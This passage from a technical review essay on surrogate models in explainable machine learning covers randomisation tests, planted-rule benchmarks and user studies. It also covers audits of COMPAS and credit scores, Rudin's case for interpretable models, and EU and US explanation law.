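3. Count the randomised networks on which the explanation fits at least as well, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

If no randomised network does as well, B = 100 gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01, and even B = 20 gives a p below 0.05.

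The researchers applied this to probes for three tasks. On 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised BERTs. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on randomised models. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The names' embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. Randomised layers reduced this to about 0.38, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the randomised layers.

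So the test removed the apparent finding about sentiment and much of the one about parts of speech. The trained layers may still contain this information, but a probe's success in finding it is not evidence that training put it there.

The test has to change slightly for surrogates, because they learn from the target's outputs, whereas the probes learned from sentiment labels. A random network also has outputs, and a tree that reproduced them would correctly explain a useless model. But randomising the target could show how much of an explanation's readable content comes from sources other than the target. For example, ProtoSurE's initial prototypes don't depend on the target, so a surrogate for a randomised language model would start with the same ones. If its final prototypes still looked like "Cleanliness" and "Service", we could learn little about the target from the fact that they make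 sense.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone from a listed postcode and ignores income. An analyst has queried it on 128 applicants, and all those from listed postcodes have low incomes while all the others have high ones. Four simple rules fit the sample perfectly:

| Rule for refusing | Listed postcode, low income (in sample) | Other postcode, high income (in sample) | Listed postcode, high income (invented) | Other postcode, low income (invented) |
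|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode (the target's rule) | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Low income | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Both together | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Either one | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

A surrogate that explains refusals by postcode and one that explains them by low income both have 100% fidelity on the original examples. The model refuses an invented, well-paid applicant from a listed postcode, which rules out "low income" and "both together". It accepts a badly paid applicant from another postcode, which rules out "either one".

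Getting the same answer from ordinary applicants would take many more queries. If one applicant in 1,000 were well paid and from a listed postcode, the analyst would need about 3,000 random queries for a 95% chance of including one. A few chosen queries are more informative than many ordinary ones when the remaining candidates agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and the analyst can work out where they differ. The analyst can do this without querying the target, by comparing two surrogates fitted to different samples. Ordinary inputs are still needed to measure fidelity, because invented applicants can't be used to measure how common such cases are.

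Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. If the lender's model refused people for either reason, the two one-feature rules would both be wrong, even though they would be simpler than the true rule and fit the sample just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a network that makes two internal copies of its input and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. An explanation that names only one copy fits every ordinary input. The researchers show that both copies matter by setting each one to 1 while the input is 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

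*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a surrogate as faithful only if it matches the network's outputs and still matches them when the researchers disable parts of the network that the surrogate doesn't mention.

The same ambiguity arises in trained models. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated 1,000 rows in which only the first of two features determined the label, but the second was perfectly correlated with it. A decision tree and a random forest were both 100% accurate. The tree's importance scores were 1.0 for the first feature and 0.0 for the second, while the forest's were 0.49 and 0.51. The difference in how the two models behave could be seen only on rows that break the correlation.

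The target model may behave erratically on invented inputs with combinations of values that never appeared in its training data. A developer can also build a model to mislead explainers that rely on invented inputs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) cites work that describes this for LIME and SHAP.

### How surrogates score on planted rules

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a neural network on about 4 million artificial rows with three features. The label was 1 when

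0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

Each feature ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The researchers defined a feature's true importance for a given row as the change in the network's output when that feature went down by one step. They then measured how much each explanation overlapped with the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Similarity to the true importances |
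|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE (a local tree surrogate) | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The tree surrogate did better than LIME, but these scores are less impressive than they seem, because an explanation that gave all three features equal importance would score 0.76 if the true importances were in the ratio 4:2:1.

The gradient's near-perfect score mostly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, and they defined the correct explanation in almost exactly the same way. KernelSHAP instead measured what happens when features are replaced by zero. Using more than 25 samples would probably have changed its results little, because three features allow only eight combinations of kept and replaced features.

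*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) adds a fourth, irrelevant feature to the same formula and gets nearly the opposite result for LIME. Its targets were ensembles of trees, and the correct importances were 4, 2, 1 and 0 for every row. For one type of ensemble, LIME's correctness score was 0.993 and SHAP's was 0.223, whereas LIME was the worst method on the other benchmark. The two benchmarks also use different targets and scores, but the results probably differ in large part because one benchmark tests explanations of small changes to a particular row and the other tests explanations of the formula as a whole.

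On a second rule, in which two features interact, LIME scored 0.000 and SHAP 0.315. These scores are consistent with misspecification, since a linear surrogate cannot represent an interaction.

LIME explains some known rules more accurately than others. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) reports that it correctly identifies the words in simple rules such as "positive if the review contains *good*". Anchors was less reliable, because its explanations could depend on how often a word appeared even though the rule only checked whether it was there. But on three credit datasets where the target was a known set of rules, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 3% to 20% for LIME, meaning that some people matched its explanation of a positive output but got a negative one under the actual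 rules.

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) tested trees that have a small linear model in each leaf. In one test with a known rule, the effect of the second feature depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether the first feature was above average, which made four regions. Two algorithms, SLIM and GUIDE, split on the right features and, at one setting, always produced four leaves. The other two, MOB and CTree, tended to split on the second feature instead. They needed many more leaves and still had lower fidelity, so in this test the trees with higher fidelity also gave the better explanation.

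Another test used the rule y = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃. When the target was a linear model that included the product term, MOB's trees had an R² of 0.999 on new data, but they averaged about 16 leaves. A reader of such a tree would see about 15 thresholds, though the target has none.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 12 surrogate and rule-extraction methods on 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. Its results support measuring how well a surrogate matches a forest's outputs separately from how well it matches the forest's structure. For regression, SLIM was generally strongest at matching the forest's outputs or predicting new data, while two rule-based methods, Node Harvest and SIRUS, did well at matching its structure. In the classification simulations, the method that best matched the forest's use of features was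 one that selects the most typical tree from the forest.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that a model trained on data with a planted rule may not have learned that rule. One of Mairhöfer and colleagues' simulations has 100 training rows and 20 features, only two of which affect the outcome. A forest trained on so few rows may well use some of the 18 irrelevant features. A faithful surrogate should then name them, but a benchmark based on the planted rule would count this as an error. Ayad and colleagues similarly warn that LIME overrates irrelevant features, but their standard gives a feature credit for being correlated with the one that matters. An explainer that correctly reported that the decision tree ignored the correlated feature would therefore score lower.

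These benchmarks provide little evidence about how many examples a surrogate needs. Herbinger and colleagues fitted every surrogate to 1,000 rows, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues kept each method's number of samples fixed, and Ayad and colleagues leave the number of rows to future work. *ProxySPEX* (2025) varies the number of queries on artificial functions with a known structure, but it scores the surrogates by R², which measures only how well they match the outputs. A simple way to fill this gap would be to plant a postcode rule, fit surrogates to between 32 and 1,024 applicants, and count how often they identify the postcode at each size.

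### Flaws planted in models of real patients

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge that real models are messier than a formula with three features, and they present their benchmark as a complement to tests on real applications. A failure on a toy target is informative if real targets share the property that caused it. In *ProxySPEX*, boosted trees did worse on a function where a group of features mattered but its smaller subgroups did not. That result may matter little for language models, because their interactions often build up from smaller ones. Success on a toy target is weaker evidence, since a real target may be harder in ways the toy leaves out.

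Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used a more realistic design. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It could only query the models, but it could send many invented patients at once.

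GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on the smallest of the reversed effects. A script the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates matched the models closely, with an average R² of 0.976, but had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in.

A surrogate could have missed the flaws and still had a high R². Suppose a flaw lowers the log-odds of death by 1 for 10% of patients, which cuts their odds to about 37% of what they should be. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across all patients, a surrogate that misses the flaw but gets everything else right has an R² of about 0.96.

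The researchers used the eight clean models to check for false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on them. Across all the models, a program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of these failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of those that failed were real features of the models but too small to pass, such as the small steps in any model made of trees. For about 15% of the checkable problems, the researchers did not find the reported pattern in the model. Such a pattern may hold only for the particular kind of patient that GPT-6 Astra had invented, or not at all.

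These results partly answer the objection, because the models were trained on data from real patients and had all the irregularities of real models. But the flaws were planted and mostly large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The study therefore doesn't show how many flaws an auditor would find without being told what kinds to expect.

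## Evidence from users and from medicine, lending and criminal justice

A judge or a loan officer usually just reads the explanation instead of querying the model, unlike the auditor in Liu and Yang's study. The explanation's value therefore also depends on what the reader concludes from it. Experiments with people can measure this, while fidelity, faithfulness and stability do not.

### Predicting what a model will do

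Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and analysed 2,166 of their predictions. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

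In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal made sure the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

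The table shows how many percentage points participants gained with each kind of explanation. It groups the same predictions in two ways, by type of data and by type of test:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
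| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Steps to an input with the opposite output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one such result by chance, so neither is strong evidence. But useful effects are still possible, since most estimates have a margin of error of 8 to 12 points.

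The result for prototypes is encouraging for ProtoSurE, but only indirectly, because Hase and Bansal's prototypes belonged to a classifier that explained its own outputs. There was no separate target model that the explanation could misrepresent.

One of their examples shows how a local surrogate can fail to help a reader predict a model's output. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but classified it as negative after "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced. LIME had given each of the five words it selected a weight below 0.04, compared with a constant term of 0.91, so its explanation did not indicate that replacing three of them would change the output. With explanations, participants got this case right in only 7 of 13 attempts.

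Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME and the combined explanations got the highest ratings, but there was no sign that people predicted better when they rated an explanation highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. So a company that asks customers whether its explanations are helpful may learn little about whether they understand the model.

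### Trusting a biased model

A surrogate can also lead people to trust a model that they would otherwise reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed this in *How do I fool you?* with law students and a model for bail decisions, which predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail.

The researchers first asked 47 students which of 37 features such a model should use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates, and most wanted it to leave out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a target model that did the opposite. It was a readable set of rules, so they could also show it to students directly. They fitted three surrogates to it and controlled which of these features each one used. Each of 41 students saw either the target's own rules or one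 of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
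| Surrogate with only the two wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the first and last percentages correspond to about 1 student in 11 and 8 in 9, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand studies. The students' written reasons also referred mainly to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but most still took the absence of race from the surrogate to mean that they could trust the model.

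Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved when such a surrogate must exist. Let d be the share of inputs on which the best readable surrogate disagrees with the target. Let r be the disagreement between the target and the best model of any complexity that avoids the prohibited features. Finally, let a be the fidelity lost when a readable surrogate of that second model has to avoid them too. Then some readable surrogate without the prohibited features disagrees with the target on at most

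d + 2r + a

of inputs. If d = 1%, r = 2% and a = 1%, its fidelity is at least 94%. The value of r is low when the other features reveal enough about race and gender to reproduce the target's outputs. A company with rich data on its customers can therefore hide a prohibited feature more easily than one with little data.

The experiment shows that reporting a surrogate's fidelity does not protect readers from being misled. It does not show how often an honest analyst would produce a misleading surrogate by accident, because the researchers made these misleading on purpose. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to measure the benefit, but the approach makes sense because it lets readers check for the problem they care about.

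### Comparing a risk score with what happened

Auditors can also deliberately include race and gender in a surrogate, even if the model's maker says that the model does not use them. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, do this to audit risk scores that they cannot query. They need a set of records that contains people's features, the scores they received and what happened to them afterwards. The method has three steps:

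1. Train a readable surrogate to predict the risk score.
2. Train a second readable model of the same form, on the same people, to predict the real outcome, such as whether they reoffended.
3. Subtract one model from the other, feature by feature, and look for differences larger than the statistical uncertainty.

Both models add up a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes terms for pairs of features:

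prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

This makes the subtraction simple. If being 19 years old adds 0.2 to the predicted risk in the surrogate and 0.6 in the outcome model, the score understates the risk for 19-year-olds by 0.4. Two decision trees that split on different features can't be subtracted this way. Some scores need rescaling before the subtraction, because an extra ten points may mean much more at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

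Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose workings they at least partly knew. One was a formula that other researchers had proposed for estimating whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the surrogate recovered those three numbers and gave the other features zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The surrogate gave weight to the eight features the police said they used and none to eight others, including race and sex.

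They then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts reoffending, using records of fewer than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the records through a public records request.

| Feature | COMPAS compared with recorded reoffending |
|---|---|
| Number of previous offences | Similar effect on both |
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70, but COMPAS gives lower risk at 18 and 19 than the outcomes support, and the two also differ above 70 |
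| Race | COMPAS gives higher risk for African Americans, and lower risk for white defendants, than the outcomes support |
| Gender | COMPAS gives higher risk for women, and lower risk for men, than the outcomes support |

These differences are reasons to investigate COMPAS, but they don't show how it works. The age groups that differ are small, with 3% of people aged 18 to 20 and 0.5% over 70. Recorded reoffending may also reflect discrimination in policing, in which case the score could be even more unfair to African Americans than the comparison suggests.

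A more basic problem is that the surrogate fit COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly, always guessing the average would give an error of about 2.9 points, so the surrogate would explain only about half of the variance. A random forest did no better, which suggests that the data limited the fit.

Tan and colleagues therefore tested whether the records lacked something that COMPAS uses. Suppose COMPAS uses employment, which affects reoffending, but the records omit employment. Both models would then tend to make larger errors for the same people, so their errors would be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and zero or very close to zero for the other three scores they audited. The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome.

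The missing features matter for the finding about race. If employment differs by race and isn't in the records, a surrogate that includes race will use race as a partial substitute for employment. The curve for race would then show a difference even if COMPAS never used race. Average scores would still differ by race, but an auditor would be wrong to tell a court that the software uses defendants' race.

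Learning from 1,000 people gave the surrogate nearly all the fidelity it could get from these records. Its error was 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 with the full training data and 1.98 after Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people whose outcomes they didn't know. Fidelity was still low because the records were missing relevant information.

Data on those 3,000 extra people could help train the surrogate but not the outcome model. Without outcome data, the surrogate would show that COMPAS gives higher scores to people with more previous offences, but not whether the increase is justified.

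The lending audit used matured loans that the online lender Lending Club had issued between 2007 and 2011. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime housing crisis, than for later ones. This pattern was much weaker in the surrogate. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have been slow to update its scores. An auditor with only the surrogate would have seen the weak pattern but had no reason to think it was too weak.

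### Deployed models and retrospective studies

COMPAS, the Chicago score and Lending Club's ratings were in real use, so these audits concern scores that affected people. But researchers fitted the surrogates to old records, and no judge, police officer or lender had the surrogates when making the decisions.

The medical studies are further from practice, because their target models were also research models. These were the diabetes forest whose odd pattern a physician explained, the hospital model in *X-FEMR* and the stroke models that Liu and Yang audited. The studies checked fidelity, medical plausibility or planted flaws, but none measured whether doctors made better decisions with a surrogate than without one. Hase and Bansal's results are a reason not to assume that a surrogate would help.

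For most of these uses, the evidence best supports using surrogates to raise suspicions that someone then tests. A physician who sees a strange branch can look up the patients, and an auditor who sees a difference between two curves can ask the vendor about it. A mistaken suspicion wastes some time, but when a court or a bank presents the surrogate as the reason for a decision, a mistake directly affects the person concerned.

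### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions shouldn't use surrogates for such decisions at all. Her argument has four premises:

1. A readable surrogate cannot match a complicated target on every input. If it did, nobody would need the target.
2. The surrogate is therefore wrong about some cases. With 90% fidelity, it is wrong about one in ten.
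3. When a single decision can do grave harm, people need to be able to rely on the explanation of that decision.
4. For such decisions, a readable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one.

She concludes that institutions should use the readable model from the start.

The first two premises are slightly too strong. Some readable trees matched a network exactly in Boix-Adserà's experiments, although in that case Rudin would sensibly advise using the tree. A lender can also check whether the surrogate's output is wrong for a particular applicant by comparing it with the target's, and could withhold the explanation whenever the two differ.

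This reply only addresses wrong outputs. The surrogate that most misled the law students disagreed with its target on 1.8% of defendants, but it left out race and gender for all of them. Checking outputs case by case would have removed those disagreements and left the misleading explanation in place for everyone else. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger when applied to reasons, because a surrogate can give the wrong reasons even when all its outputs match the target's.

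The third premise seems right, but a person can sometimes rely on one statement without relying on the whole surrogate. For example, a bank can check the claim "The bank would have approved you if your income had been €300 a month higher" with a single query to the real model. If the check succeeds, the claim is true even if the surrogate that suggested it is poor, but the applicant still doesn't know whether the bank also uses their postcode.

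Rudin supports the fourth premise with a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and the number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. Tan and colleagues' results point the same way, although they were not testing this claim. They trained models of different complexity to predict real outcomes and measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

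| Outcome | Linear model | Curves for features and pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Loan default (Lending Club) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Involvement in a shooting (Chicago) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Carrying a weapon (New York) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The forest was ahead only for weapons, where the margins of error overlap. All four datasets are tables with a modest number of meaningful features, the kind of data on which readable models do best. Many decisions in lending and criminal justice use such data. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson go further and doubt that an opaque model is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. They add that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. If so, a bank's use of an opaque model is weak evidence that it needs one.

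The bail experiment also supports Rudin, although Lakkaraju and Bastani designed it for another purpose. The model being explained was readable but still biased. Its rules let people see the bias, and about ten of the eleven students who read them rejected the model.

#### Models that read text

The most serious objection to the fourth premise is that no small readable model matches a language model on open text, such as free-form questions about a patient's notes. Boix-Adserà also thinks that small trees do not match language models on such text.

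But the objection is a weak defense of surrogates. A tree that is too simple to answer questions about patients' notes is also too simple to reproduce how the language model answers them. A surrogate can succeed on a narrow task, but then it becomes a candidate to replace the language model. Given its fidelity on hotel reviews, ProtoSurE's accuracy there must be within 1.6 points of Llama-3.1-8B's, so a hotel chain that trusted the surrogate as an explanation could use it to sort the reviews instead.

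This dilemma is less sharp in an intermediate range of fidelity. A hospital may not accept a five-point loss in accuracy, but a surrogate with 95% fidelity may still help it find faults. ProtoSurE also depends on an uninterpretable pretrained encoder, so replacing the language model with ProtoSurE would not give Rudin the transparency she wants.

Institutions can sometimes use a language model only to extract facts from an application instead, such as two missed payments in the past year, and then apply a short published rule to those facts to make the decision. A clerk or the applicant could check each fact against the documents. This works when people can state in advance which facts should count, so it wouldn't work for a diagnosis that depends on subtle patterns in a long medical history.

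#### People who cannot choose the model

Rudin's advice to prefer a readable model helps institutions that choose which model to use, but not a regulator, journalist or defendant facing a model that someone else chose. Tan and colleagues were in the same position. For outsiders, an imperfect surrogate may be better than no information if they treat its findings as hypotheses. This is compatible with Rudin's view that the court should not have bought an opaque score.

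### What the law requires

#### The EU Court of Justice on credit scores

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

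The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

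The words "actually applied" are a problem for surrogates because a surrogate is by definition a different procedure from the one that produced the score. A company could still use a surrogate to draft a description, as long as it checked the description against the real model. If the surrogate used income but the model used only postcode, an unchecked description would misinform the customer about which data the company had used, even if the surrogate had high fidelity.

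The company can show a customer what would have changed the result without using a surrogate, by rerunning the real model with a higher income or fewer debts and reporting what happens. The ruling also affects readable models, because a company that publishes a 200-row scorecard would still have to explain it in terms the customer can follow.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, including credit. People can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider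 harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may therefore limit the right's practical effect.

As of December 2026, it is unclear how far people can already use this right. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

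However, the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and the amendments don't settle whether Article 86 can apply before they take effect. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A refused applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the systems in Annex III, and that Annex III already exists.

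They also limit the right for older systems. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. A credit model that a private bank introduced in 2025 and never redesigned might therefore stay outside Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

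Where the right does apply, a surrogate could supply at most part of the explanation. It might help to identify the main elements of a decision, though it would again need to be checked against the target model. The surrogate imitates only the model, so it can't describe the system's role in the procedure, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could overrule it.

#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

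The US rules are older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

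These rules do not prohibit approximate methods of finding the reasons, but the reasons must be accurate. A surrogate's average fidelity does not measure whether its reasons are accurate. If a lender refused 10,000 people a year and its surrogate gave a wrong principal reason for 5% of them, 500 people would receive a false notice, even if the surrogate reproduced every refusal.

Instability is a problem in lending too. If a lender's explanation method varied as much as LIME did on the sepsis patients, the lender could give the same applicant different reasons on different days, and some of those reasons would not be the principal ones.

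The commentary gives examples of acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In one, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who narrowly passed. This is easy with a scorecard, where each factor has its own points. In an opaque model, a factor's effect can depend on the other factors, so the lender has to estimate that effect.

A lender can estimate each factor's effect without a surrogate by replacing the applicant's values one at a time with values typical of people who just passed, and querying the real model to see how much the score rises. With 20 factors, that takes 20 queries per applicant. This method misses cases where either of two factors is enough to keep the score down, because changing one leaves the other in place. Testing every pair as well would take another 190 queries, which costs little if the lender runs the model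 itself but may be expensive if it pays a vendor for each score.
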